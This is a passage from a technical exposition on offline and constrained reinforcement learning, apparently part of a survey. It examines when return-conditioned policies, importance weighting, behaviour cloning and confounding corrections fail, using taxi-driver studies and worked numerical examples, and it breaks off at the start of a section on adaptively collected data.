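The rest is addition. The gap can never exceed $H$, so each step before the last adds at most $Hc_z(\delta) + 2\epsilon HC_z$ to the weighted error. The last step adds at most $2\epsilon H\bar C_z + 2\delta C_z$. Noise has a different effect at the last step because no later action can make up for it. Wachi and colleagues also give a finer bound, which lets the noise level $\delta_t$ vary by step:

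$$\frac{2\bar C_z\,(H^2\epsilon + \delta_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} Hc_z(\delta_t)}{\eta_z}.$$

If the operator reacts to past costs, the shift equation no longer holds. A cost of 0.51 may lead to quite different driving from a cost of 0.50, so the two densities need not resemble each other.

This also explains why Wachi and colleagues can drop the assumption in Corollary 1, where $\delta = 0$. Apart from rare exceptions, there is then no shift to control. The term $c_z(0)$ is zero, and the bound becomes

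$$\frac{2\bar C_z H^2\epsilon}{\eta_z}.$$

The exceptions can still occur, and the operator may react to them in any way. The term with $\epsilon$ already allows for the worst outcome, as in the older theorem.

### Estimation error

The policy $\beta_z$ is what training would produce with unlimited data and a perfect model. An actual policy $\hat\pi_z$ comes from $n$ episodes and a particular neural network. Wachi and colleagues split its distance from the target into three parts:

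$$J(\hat\pi_z) - z = \underbrace{J(\beta_z) - z}_{\text{return conditioning}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*_z) - J(\beta_z)}_{\text{limits of the model}} + \underbrace{J(\hat\pi_z) - J(\pi^*_z)}_{\text{limited data}},$$

where $\pi^*_z$ is the policy that the same model would learn from unlimited data. Theorem 5 bounds the error from return conditioning. For the limits of the model, the paper gives the bound $H^2\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{fit}}/2}$. Here $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ measures how far the model's best approximation is from the correct action probabilities, plus the penalty on its parameters.

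This second bound looks too optimistic for unusual targets. The quantity $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is an average over the returns in the data, so it can be small even if the model fits a rare return badly. A similar bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues accounts for this by dividing by the return coverage, but the bound of Wachi and colleagues has no such factor.

Theorem 4 combines the three parts:

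$$\left\|J(\hat\pi_z) - z - \frac{H^2}{\sqrt n}\,\mathcal F(z)\right\|_\infty \le \varepsilon(z) + o_P\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The term $\varepsilon(z)$ is the sum of the bounds on return conditioning and on the model. The last term covers errors that vanish faster than $1/\sqrt n$ as the log grows. The function $\mathcal F$ is drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero, so its values at any finite set of targets are jointly normal. If the model responds smoothly to its target, $\mathcal F$ is also smooth, and a policy that overshoots a target cost of 0.70 is likely to overshoot 0.71 by a similar amount. Wachi and colleagues use this similarity when they adjust the targets after training.

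Collecting four times as many episodes halves the estimation error but does not change $\varepsilon(z)$. The assumption of reward-independent behaviour matters only for the part of $\varepsilon(z)$ that comes from return conditioning, so more episodes from an operator who violates the assumption do not restore the guarantee.

### A counterexample

A two-step problem shows how large the error can be. The appendix of Wachi and colleagues allows any number of rewards and costs, so the example needs only one cost. In the first step, the cart leaves the loading bay at a cost drawn uniformly between 0.49 and 0.51, whatever the operator does. In the second step, the operator chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and the cost equals the speed. The state at the second step is always the same.

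The operator tries to compensate for the first cost. If that cost was below 0.5, the operator draws the speed uniformly from 0.5 to 1, and otherwise from 0 to 0.5. The target for the total cost is 0.75.

Apart from reward-independent behaviour, the assumptions of Theorem 5 hold. The noise $\delta$ is 0.01 and there are no exceptions, so $\epsilon$ is zero. The density of a total of 0.75 is 2 after a high first cost and 0 after a low one, which gives $\bar C_z = 2$. At the start it is the average of the two, so the return coverage $\eta_z$ is 1. All these densities are flat around 0.75, so $c_z(\delta)$ is zero. The bound would be

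$$\frac{2 \times 2 \times 0.01}{1} = 0.04.$$

The finer bound would even be zero, because the second cost has no noise.

The return-conditioned policy does much worse:

| First cost | Speeds in the log | Speed needed for a total of 0.75 | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 1.245 if the policy falls back on the operator's behaviour |
| 0.5 or above | 0 to 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.25 | 0.75 |

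After a high first cost, the policy picks the speed that brings the total to exactly 0.75. After a low first cost, the target never occurs in the data, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. If the policy then falls back on the behaviour policy, its average speed is 0.75 and the total averages 1.245. Over all episodes the average cost is

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1.245 = 0.9975.$$

The error is therefore about 0.25, six times the bound. Even if the policy chose the lowest-cost speed recorded after a low first cost, which is 0.5, the average would still be about 0.87. A hospital with a limit of 0.8 and a target of 0.75 would exceed its limit in both cases, though it might consider the target safe because an error of 0.04 would leave the average at 0.79.

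Reducing the noise doesn't help. If the first cost lies between 0.499 and 0.501, the bound falls to 0.004, but the average cost remains about 1.0 because the operator's reaction depends on which side of 0.5 the first cost falls, however narrow the range. An operator who reacts the opposite way, slowing down after a low cost and speeding up after a high one, leaves the same kind of gap after high costs.

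After a low first cost, the policy misses its target by about 0.5, but the density of the target is zero, so the weighted error $\phi$ is also zero. Applying the proof here would wrongly treat this history as harmless, even though the policy reaches it half the time because the first cost is random. If behaviour were reward-independent, noise in the last reward or cost could lower the density by at most $c_z(\delta)$, so it could not take the policy from a well-covered target to one with no coverage.

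Suppose a second operator draws the speed uniformly from 0 to 1 whatever the first cost was. The policy always needs a speed between 0.24 and 0.26, and this operator's log contains such speeds after every first cost, so the policy meets the target exactly. Both operators choose all speeds equally often overall, and the return coverage of the target from the start is 1 for both, so neither a chart of the recorded speeds nor the coverage would reveal the difference.

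Still, reward-independent behaviour is sufficient for the guarantee, but a policy can sometimes do well without it. Suppose an operator draws a speed between 0 and 1 after a low first cost, and between 0 and 0.5 after a high one. This operator reacts to cost, but the log always contains the speed that the policy needs, so the policy meets the target exactly. The proof would also work under the weaker assumption that a small change in a past cost changes the density of the target only slightly. Many gradual reactions would satisfy this assumption, but the sharp cut-off at 0.5 does not.

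### What a neural network might do in the gap

A neural network may also do better than the counterexample suggests. In every recorded episode, the speed at the second step equals the remaining cost. A constrained decision transformer receives the remaining cost target as an input, so it might learn this rule from the whole log. After a first cost of 0.495, it would then meet the target by choosing a speed of 0.255, even though no recorded episode has such a speed after a low first cost. But the network can also infer the first cost from the history, and might instead learn that high speeds follow low first costs. The theorem doesn't determine which rule the network learns, because it relies on Bayes' rule only where the formula is well defined.

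Experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues give some reason for caution. They trained policies to move a point around a wall, and set target returns that no recorded episode from the starting area had reached. A simple return-conditioned network defaulted to the behaviour policy. This worked on one dataset, because that policy led to places from which other episodes had reached the goal. The network failed on a second dataset, where extra episodes led away from those places. The decision transformer, which uses a history of past steps, failed even on the easier dataset.

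Liu and colleagues had better results with target costs higher than any in their data. The constrained decision transformer's actual cost levelled off and stayed within the limit. However, they changed the target for the whole episode and didn't test gaps that appear only after particular past costs.

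## What goes wrong for other methods when behaviour reacts to costs earlier in the same episode?

People react to what they have already received, and some of the best evidence comes from taxi drivers. After every fare, a driver decides whether to keep working or stop for the day. If we treat a shift as an episode and the fares as rewards, a driver who is more likely to stop after a high-earning hour, in otherwise identical circumstances, violates the assumption of reward-independent behaviour.

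Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, studied all of the approximately 173 million trips made by New York's medallion taxis in 2013. They discarded shifts with missing or inconsistent records, which left 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers. For trips that ended about 8.5 hours into a shift, they estimated how the chance of ending the shift changes with earnings when the driver, the hours worked, the time and date, the neighbourhood and the weather stay the same.

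Drivers stopped after 13.2% of these trips. An extra 10% in earnings, or $26, raised this only to about 13.6%, but the same $26 raised it to about 14.6% if it came in the eighth hour. Money earned in the first four hours had little or no effect.

Thakral and Tô explain this with an earnings target that changes during the shift. Drivers start a shift expecting to earn a certain amount, and have less reason to continue once they have earned more than that. But the target gradually adjusts to unexpected earnings, by about 40% within an hour and 90% within four hours, so an early windfall has little effect by the end of the shift. They found no significant link between stopping and the previous day's earnings, which suggests that the reaction stays within one episode.

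Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, offer a different explanation. Long trips out of Manhattan pay well but leave the driver where passengers are scarce. Drivers earn $5 to $55 more per hour than the baseline of about $39 on the way there, and $7 to $25 less on the next fare. A driver who looks ahead may therefore go home after such a trip, whatever it paid. When Buchholz, Shum and Xu separated earnings by destination, extra money in the eighth hour made stopping much more likely if it came from trips to places with poor prospects, and less likely if the prospects were good.

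Their explanation fits the eighth hour better than the seventh. In the same analysis, extra money in the seventh hour also made stopping more likely, but the effect came from trips to places with good prospects. The estimate for places with poor prospects was small and not statistically significant.

Evidence from Singapore is harder to explain by location. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* examines what drivers do after a passenger cancels a booking or doesn't turn up, which costs them income without taking them on a long trip to the outskirts. After these losses, drivers worked longer, took fewer breaks and drove faster, mostly within the first hour, and the faster driving matters for safety.

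Whether such a log violates the assumption depends on what it records. If New York's drivers respond only to where a trip leaves them, the log can satisfy the assumption only if it records locations. The meter computes fares from distance and time, so sufficiently detailed records of past trips would determine past earnings, and the assumption would then hold automatically.

### Evaluating a policy with importance weights

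The consequences are easier to see with a made-up driver who reacts much more strongly. Each episode has two legs. The first leg has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the recorded state afterwards is the same either way. On the second leg, a risky action costs 1 and a cautious one costs 0. The driver chooses the risky action 90% of the time after a first cost of 0, and 10% of the time after a first cost of 1.

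| First cost | Second action | Share of episodes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Risky | 45% | 1 |
| 0 | Cautious | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | Risky | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | Cautious | 45% | 1 |

An analyst wants to know what it would cost to take the risk every time. The true answer is 0.5 for the first leg plus 1 for the second, or 1.5. But if the analyst simply averages the total cost of the episodes in which the driver took the risk, the result is

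$$\frac{0.45 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2}{0.5} = 1.1.$$

The average is too low because the driver mostly took the risk when the first cost was low. In nine in ten of those episodes, the first cost was 0.

Importance weighting is the standard way to evaluate one policy on the records of another. It multiplies each episode's total by the ratio of two probabilities, the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy $\pi$ and their probability under the behaviour policy:

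$$\hat J_g(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}{\hat\beta(a_t^{(i)} \mid \cdot)}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{H} g_t^{(i)}.$$

As Murphy notes, an analyst who doesn't know the behaviour policy can estimate it from the log. In this example, whether the answer is right depends on what the estimate, $\hat\beta$, is conditioned on.

Suppose the estimate looks only at the state. The driver takes the risk on half of all second legs, so $\hat\beta$ is 0.5. Risky episodes get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and cautious ones get 0, because the new policy never produces them. The result is again

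$$0.45 \times 2 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 \times 2 = 1.1.$$

With the correct probabilities given the history, a risky episode has a weight of 1/0.9 if the first cost was 0 and 1/0.1 = 10 if it was 1. This gives

$$0.45 \times \frac{1}{0.9} \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 \times 2 = 1.5.$$

A correct weight for the second action averages 1 after any first cost, so it does not change the first leg's average cost. The pooled weight averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 after a first cost of 0 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 after a first cost of 1. This overcounts episodes whose first leg cost 0 and lowers the first leg's estimated cost from 0.5 to 0.1. The second leg's estimate is correct, but more episodes from the same driver would not remove the error in the first leg's estimate.

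The same mistake raises the estimated cost of always choosing the cautious action: the pooled weights give 0.9, but the true cost is 0.5. The risky policy actually costs 1.0 more than the cautious one, but the estimated difference is only 0.2. With a limit of 1.2 on the average cost, the analyst would approve the risky policy because its estimated cost is 1.1, even though its true cost of 1.5 is over the limit.

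### Weighting each step separately

The first cost comes before the second action, so there is no need to multiply it by that action's weight. Murphy describes a version of importance weighting that multiplies each reward only by the weights of actions up to that point. For costs it is

$$\hat J_g(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k^{(i)} \mid s_k^{(i)})}{\hat\beta(a_k^{(i)} \mid \cdot)}\right) g_t^{(i)}.$$

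In the example, the first leg now contributes its plain average of 0.5. The second contributes 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the total is 1.5 even with the pooled probability.

Murphy presents this version as a way to reduce variance, and it does so when the probabilities are correct. With 1,000 episodes and the true probabilities given the history, the standard error is about 0.14 for weighting whole episodes and 0.07 for weighting each step. In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) show that when the analyst estimates those probabilities, conditioning on more of the history reduces variance in large samples but increases bias in small ones.

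Weighting each step does not always rescue the pooled probability. Add a third leg with the same choice and the same costs, on which the driver again takes the risk with probability 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the first cost. The driver takes both risks in

$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 41\%$$

of episodes. The pooled probabilities would suggest 25%, so these episodes get a weight of 4. The estimated cost of the third leg is then 0.41 × 4 = 1.64, although no leg can cost more than 1.

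Here the analyst can correct the estimate without looking at costs. The driver took the third risk in 82% of the episodes that included the second. Using 0.82 instead of 0.5 as the probability of the third action gives a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.82), and the estimate becomes exactly 1.

This works in general if the state is complete, so that the recorded state and action determine the probabilities of the next cost and the next state. Weighting each step then requires only the probability of each action given past states and actions, whereas weighting whole episodes requires the probability of each action given past costs as well. When behaviour is reward-independent, these two probabilities are equal, so an analyst who ignores past costs can use either method.

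### Average costs per state and action

Value learning, which averages the cost of each action in each state, also gives the right answer for the two-leg driver. In this log, the first leg costs 0.5 on average and a risky second leg costs 1, for a total of 1.5.

CausalDM's *Preliminary*, a chapter of an online guide to causal decision-making, states the assumptions behind this. If sequential ignorability holds and the average outcome of an action depends only on the current state, then

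$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t, a_t, \text{earlier states, actions and costs}] = \kappa(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\kappa(s,a)$ now stands for the average cost of action $a$ in state $s$. As with the nervous operator of the hospital cart, the driver's reaction changes which episodes contain the risky action, but not what that action costs.

### Copying the driver

A behaviour-cloning program that sees only the state will take the risk on half of its second legs, regardless of the first cost. Its average total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the driver's. The spread around that average is quite different:

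| Total cost | Driver | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 5% | 25% |

The driver's second cost tends to offset the first, unlike the clone's. The cost of each leg has a variance of 0.25 for both the driver and the clone. The clone's two costs are independent, so their total has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The driver's costs have a covariance of −0.2, which reduces the variance of the total to 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1.

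The equal averages are no accident. According to a standard theorem, which appears in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*, some Markov policy visits every state and takes every action there just as often as any given history-dependent policy. Let $d_t(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode of the behaviour policy has state $s$ and action $a$ at step $t$. The matching policy is

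$$m_t(a \mid s) = \frac{d_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_t(s,a')},$$

which is the pooled probability of the action. A clone that sees the state and the time step learns exactly this policy if it has unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

The proof goes forward one step at a time. Both policies start from the same distribution of states. If their states have the same distribution at step $t$, then $m_t$ also gives the same distribution of states and actions, by its definition. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the distributions agree at step $t+1$ as well. Since the expected cost return is

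$$J_g = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\,\kappa(s,a),$$

the two policies have the same expected cost, and by the same argument the same expected return.

*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the corresponding result for discounted processes that run indefinitely. In that setting, the matching policy need not depend on the time step either. But its probabilities come from frequencies that give earlier steps more weight, so a clone trained with equal weight on every step may not match them.

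The theorem can fail when the process never ends and there is no discount. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives the example of a policy that picks one of two actions at random on the first step and then takes the first action forever. On average, it takes the second action 0.5 times in total. A policy that depends only on the state can't match that average, because it takes the second action either never or infinitely often. Episodes of fixed length avoid the problem because all their counts are finite.

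The constraint in a constrained Markov decision process limits the expected cost, so the theorem implies that if the driver meets the limit on average, a perfect clone does too. The guarantee of Wachi and colleagues also concerns averages over episodes.

A hard budget limits the cost of every episode, and the theorem does not guarantee that a clone stays within it. With a budget of 1, the driver exceeds it in 5% of episodes and the clone in 25%. A driver who took the risk only after a first cost of 0 would finish every episode with a total cost of exactly 1. A clone of this driver that sees only the state would again take the risk half the time, and would exceed the budget in a quarter of its episodes. More data would not fix this, even in unlimited amounts, because the frequencies $d_t(s,a)$ don't record which first cost preceded which second action.

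Since costs can't be negative, the average limits how often the total can be high. A policy with an average total of 1 can reach 2 in at most half of its episodes. But to keep to a hard budget as reliably as the driver does, a clone usually needs the information the driver was reacting to, for example through a state that includes the running total of costs.

When behaviour is reward-independent, a clone that takes past states and actions as input has all the information that the behaviour policy used. With unlimited data, it reproduces the probability of every possible episode, and therefore the distribution of total costs. A clone that takes only the current state as input may not, because a reward-independent driver can still react to past actions.

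### Hidden traffic

So far the driver's state has been complete. Now suppose that traffic, which is not recorded, determines the costs on both legs. Traffic is bad on half the days and stays the same for both legs. In bad traffic, the first leg and a risky second leg each have a cost of 1. All other costs are 0, including that of a cautious second leg in bad traffic. The driver reacts to the first cost as before.

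The driver now takes the risk in good traffic in 45% of episodes and in bad traffic in 5%. In the log, the average cost of a risky second leg is therefore

$$\frac{0.05}{0.45 + 0.05} = 0.1,$$

but if somebody took the risk every day, it would be 0.5. Value learning repeats the error because its average for "second leg, risky" mixes mostly good days with a few bad ones. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which the episodes that the driver selected were representative as far as the second cost was concerned.

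The first cost reveals the traffic, so the analyst can fix the estimate by averaging separately for each first cost. The cost of Risk is 0 after a first cost of 0, and 1 after a first cost of 1. Each case occurs on half the days, which gives the correct average of 0.5.

The table compares estimates of the total cost of always taking the risk.

| Method | Complete state (true cost 1.5) | Hidden traffic (true cost 1.0) |
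|---|---|---|
| Weighting whole episodes, pooled probability | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Weighting each step, pooled probability | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Average cost per state and action | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Either form of weighting, probabilities given the history | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average cost per state, action and first cost | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Importance weighting with the full history still works because the traffic affects the driver only through the recorded first cost. The formula does not require the next cost to depend only on the current state.

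A learner that ignores the first cost also misses a better policy, which is to drive riskily on the second leg after a first cost of 0 and cautiously after a first cost of 1. The second leg's cost is then always 0. If risky driving saves time, this policy still gets half of that benefit.

The repair works only if the driver has no other source of information. Suppose the driver can see the traffic, and takes the risk with probability 0.9 in good traffic and 0.1 in bad traffic. The first cost now matches the traffic only 80% of the time.

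| First cost | Average cost of risk in the log | True average cost of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Averaged over both cases, the estimate is 0.17, which is a little better than 0.1 but still far from 0.5. Even knowing the driver's exact probabilities given the recorded history would not help, because something missing from the log affects both the driver's choice and the second cost. Available methods for this problem need either additional measurements or an assumption about how strong the hidden cause is.

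### Proxy variables

Proxy methods use imperfect signs of the hidden cause. Suppose a camera on the second leg reports the traffic as clear or crowded and is right 80% of the time. The driver doesn't see the report. Given the traffic, the camera's errors are independent of the errors in the first cost.

The analyst looks for two numbers, $h(\text{clear})$ and $h(\text{crowded})$, that can stand in for the cost of taking the risk. Among risky second legs, the average of $h$ must equal the average recorded cost, both after a first cost of 0 and after a first cost of 1. The camera reports crowded traffic on 21.6% of risky legs in the first case and 38.5% in the second, so the equations are

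$$0.784\,h(\text{clear}) + 0.216\,h(\text{crowded}) = 0.027,$$
$$0.615\,h(\text{clear}) + 0.385\,h(\text{crowded}) = 0.308.$$

Up to rounding, the solution is $h(\text{clear}) = -1/3$ and $h(\text{crowded}) = 4/3$. Neither value is a possible cost, but $h$ averages 0 in good traffic and 1 in bad traffic, which matches the true cost. The camera shows crowded traffic on half of all days, so the estimated cost of always taking the risk is (−1/3 + 4/3)/2 = 0.5.

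*Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to longer episodes and to learning a policy. In its setting, the behaviour policy sees the true state, but the log contains only partial observations of it. One example is a physician whose treatment depends on a patient's mood or social circumstances, which the hospital leaves out of the data for privacy. Another is a human driver who uses more information than the car's cameras and laser sensors record.

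The method uses past and current observations as the two proxies. Functions like $h$, called bridge functions, satisfy a chain of equations that runs backwards from the last step. With limited data, many functions nearly satisfy these equations, so the algorithm keeps all the plausible ones and, like the actor-critic method of Zanette and colleagues, picks the policy with the best worst-case value across them.

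For $n$ episodes of length $H$, Lu and colleagues prove that the suboptimality is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log \mathcal N}{n}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the classes of functions that the algorithm searches. The data need to cover the best policy but not every other policy.

The result depends heavily on the proxies. If the first cost had no relation to the traffic, the two equations in the example would be identical and would not determine $h$. If the relation is weak, the equations are nearly identical, so a small sampling error can greatly change the estimate of $h$. The log alone is also not enough to confirm that the camera and the first cost have no common source of error besides the traffic.

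### Instrumental variables

An instrument is a recorded variable that affects the action but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, a dispatcher might toss a coin to decide whether to suggest the risky or the cautious action. In good traffic, the driver takes the risk with probability 1 if the dispatcher suggests it and 0.8 otherwise. In bad traffic, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.

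| Suggestion | Driver takes the risk | Average cost of the second leg |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 60% | 0.1 |
| Cautious | 40% | 0 |

The coin has nothing to do with the traffic, so the difference in cost must come from the extra risks, and the analyst doesn't need to observe the traffic. Suggesting the risky action raises risk-taking by 20 percentage points and cost by 0.1, which gives the correct cost of taking the risk, 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

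*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) builds this kind of comparison into both value learning and importance weighting. The method requires that the instrument changes the action, is independent of the hidden cause given the state, and affects later states and rewards only through the action. It also makes two further assumptions that would matter for the driver.

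One condition is that the instrument shifts the probability of each action by the same amount whatever the hidden cause is. The dispatcher's suggestions meet this condition because they add 0.2 to the probability in both good and bad traffic. If the driver instead followed suggestions only in good traffic, and took the risk 10% of the time in bad traffic whatever the suggestion, the average cost would be the same after both suggestions, and taking the risk would appear to have no effect on cost.

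The other assumption is that, given the current state, the hidden cause is independent of earlier states, actions and hidden causes. Traffic that lasts for both legs violates this. Fu and colleagues also derive a formula that doesn't need the assumption, but it multiplies weights over all steps and requires complete trajectories, which in their setting never end. Episodes of fixed length do give complete trajectories, but the product of weights makes the estimate very noisy when there are many steps.

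If the analyst left past costs out of the state and treated them as a hidden cause, a driver's reaction to them would usually violate the memory assumption as well, because past costs depend on past actions. Since the log contains the costs, it is simpler to include them in the state and use the instrument only for causes that nobody recorded.

With $N$ episodes of $T$ steps each, Fu and colleagues prove that the suboptimality shrinks at the rate

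$$\frac{\log(NT)}{\sqrt{NT}}.$$

Both longer episodes and more episodes therefore help. The version based on value learning needs the data to cover only the best policy in the class being considered. The version based on importance weighting needs the data to cover every policy in the class, but it makes weaker assumptions about the value functions. A third version combines the two and works if either set of assumptions holds. Fu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data modelled on kidney transplant patients' records.

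### Sensitivity bounds

Without proxies or an instrument, an analyst can still calculate a range of possible answers. In the hidden-traffic log, the driver takes the risk on half the days, at an average cost of 0.1. On the other half, the cost of taking it is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, so the average cost of always taking the risk is between 0.05 and 0.55.

An assumption about the strength of the hidden cause narrows the range. The pooled odds that the driver takes the risk are even. Suppose the analyst assumes that traffic changes these odds by at most a factor of three in either direction, so that the true probability on any day lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Each risky episode then gets a weight between 1/0.75 and 1/0.25, or 1.33 and 4. Costly risks make up 5% of all episodes, so the range is 0.07 (0.05 × 1.33) to 0.20 (0.05 × 4).

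The true cost of 0.5 is outside this range because traffic changes the driver's odds by a factor of nine. Using that factor gives a range of 0.06 to 0.50, which just includes the true cost. The analyst can't work out the right factor from the log, so someone who knows the drivers has to judge how much the drivers can see that the data do not record.

Fu and colleagues describe two sets of assumptions that limit the hidden cause when evaluating a policy over many steps. Kallus and Zhou (2020) assume that its strength is bounded and that it has no memory. Namkoong and colleagues (2020) assume that it affects only one decision in an episode. Their assumption would suit a log in which the driver could see the traffic at one junction and relied on recorded information everywhere else.

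## What changes when the behaviour policy is revised between episodes?

In much recorded data, the policy stays fixed during an episode but is revised afterwards based on the results. This differs from reacting to rewards within an episode, as a taxi driver does by stopping after a good hour. A training algorithm revises its policy between episodes when it learns from its replay buffer, a store of its own past episodes. A clinical trial does so when it assigns new patients to the treatment that has worked better so far. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, describes updating between episodes as the usual practice and notes that the resulting data are not independent.

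Behaviour can still be reward-independent within each episode. For example, the hospital cart might follow a Markov policy that engineers retune every Saturday to reduce near misses. But the logged episodes are then no longer independent draws from a single policy, which is the other assumption Wachi and colleagues make.

### A coin tossed again only after a win

Suppose an option pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone tries it once, and tries it again only if it paid 1.

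| Results | Probability | Number of tries | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 1 | 25% | 2 | 1 |

The true average is 0.5, but the expected sample mean is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.375.$$

A second try happens only after a lucky start, and on average it pulls the mean back towards 0.5. The mean therefore stays at 0 after an unlucky start.

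If 1,000 people do this independently, they make about 1,500 tries and earn about 750 in total, so total reward divided by total tries is close to 0.5. As more people join, this ratio tends to 0.5, but the average of their individual means tends to 0.375. A training log is usually like one person's record, so its analyst has no other repetitions to pool.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Write $N$ for the number of tries, $\bar X$ for the sample mean and $\mu$ for the true average. Each try pays $\mu$ on average, however the earlier results led to it, so the expected total reward is $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[N]$. Since the total is also $N\bar X$, it follows that

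$$\mathbb{E}[\bar X] - \mu = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N, \bar X)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

In the example, the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125. It comes entirely from the link between how good the option looked and how often the person tried it.

For safety costs, the direction of the bias depends on why people repeat an action. If a cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability and an operator tries the action a second time only after a cost of 0, the expected mean of the recorded costs is 0.625, above the true mean of 0.5. If a test team instead repeats the action only after an incident, to check whether it was a fluke, the expected mean is 0.375, and the action looks safer than it is.

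### Bias and confidence intervals

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that sample means are too low on average under two conditions:

- If the rule for collecting data would choose an option, it would still choose it if the option had a higher sample mean from the same number of tries.
- When the rule does not choose an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

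Under these two conditions, no option's sample mean is too high on average. The mean is unbiased only if the number of times the option is tried doesn't depend on its own results. Many standard algorithms for choosing between options meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always takes the option with the highest sample mean.

The best option does not always have the smallest bias. Suppose two options pay 1 with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and 0 otherwise. The greedy rule tries each once and then repeats the better one, choosing the first if they tie. Nie and colleagues calculate the biases as

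$$-\tfrac12\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac12\,p_2(1-p_2)(1-p_1).$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the biases are −0.036 and −0.008. The expected sample means are therefore 0.864 and 0.792, so the better option's advantage appears to be about 0.07 instead of 0.10.

In a simulation with three options and 500 rounds, the best option's bias soon approached zero under an algorithm that adds a bonus for options with few tries. Under the greedy rule, the bias levelled off, because that rule can permanently stop selecting the best option after an unlucky start.

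A small bias can distort a statistical test if it shrinks no faster than the standard error. For example, a trial might give $m$ patients a new treatment that is in fact exactly as good as a known standard. If their average result is below the standard, the trial stops. Otherwise, it treats another $3m$ patients.

The usual test statistic, the error of the mean divided by its standard error, should average 0. Here it averages about −0.2, however many patients there are. A test for harm with a nominal error rate of 5% then gives a false positive in about 5.6% of trials, and a test for benefit does so in about 4.4%. A two-sided test still has the correct error rate, because the extra false positives in one direction offset the missing ones in the other.

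Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy showed in 2020 that the usual normal approximation can fail in trials that revise the treatment probabilities after each batch of patients, according to Ganesaraman and Kosorok's *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026). The approximation fails when those probabilities still depend on chance with large batches. If two treatments are equally good, for example, luck in the first batch can decide which one most later patients receive. A nominal 95% confidence interval may then contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

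In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) simulate the experiment to estimate the distribution of the sample means. Their confidence intervals reached the desired coverage and were up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, work out how large the bias is for UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives each option the score

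$$\bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N}}$$

in round $t$ and picks the highest. They also credit Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo with 2019 results on the direction of the bias and general limits on its size. If several options tie for best, the test statistic for each of them averages approximately

$$-\left(1-\frac1m\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln T}}$$

after $T$ rounds, where $m$ is now the number of tied options and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward.

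Wang and colleagues emphasise how slowly the bias shrinks. For two fair coins, the formula gives −0.067 standard errors after a thousand rounds and −0.048 after a million. Both values are small, so for rewards of this kind the bias is a minor problem to begin with. The algorithm rarely tries options that are clearly worse than the best, so their estimates have a different problem, a large standard error. If there is a single best option, its bias is negligible in a long log.

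More exploration reduces the bias but lowers the expected reward. In the family of algorithms that Wang and colleagues study, halving the bias relative to the standard error requires about four times the regret, which is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

### Evaluating a policy: the tape argument

Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the question from single options to whole episodes. In their setting, there are finitely many states and actions, and each episode has its own Markov policy, which may depend in any way on earlier episodes. To evaluate a new policy, the analyst estimates from the log the average reward and next-state probabilities for every step, state and action. The policy's estimated return is its return in a model built from these estimates.

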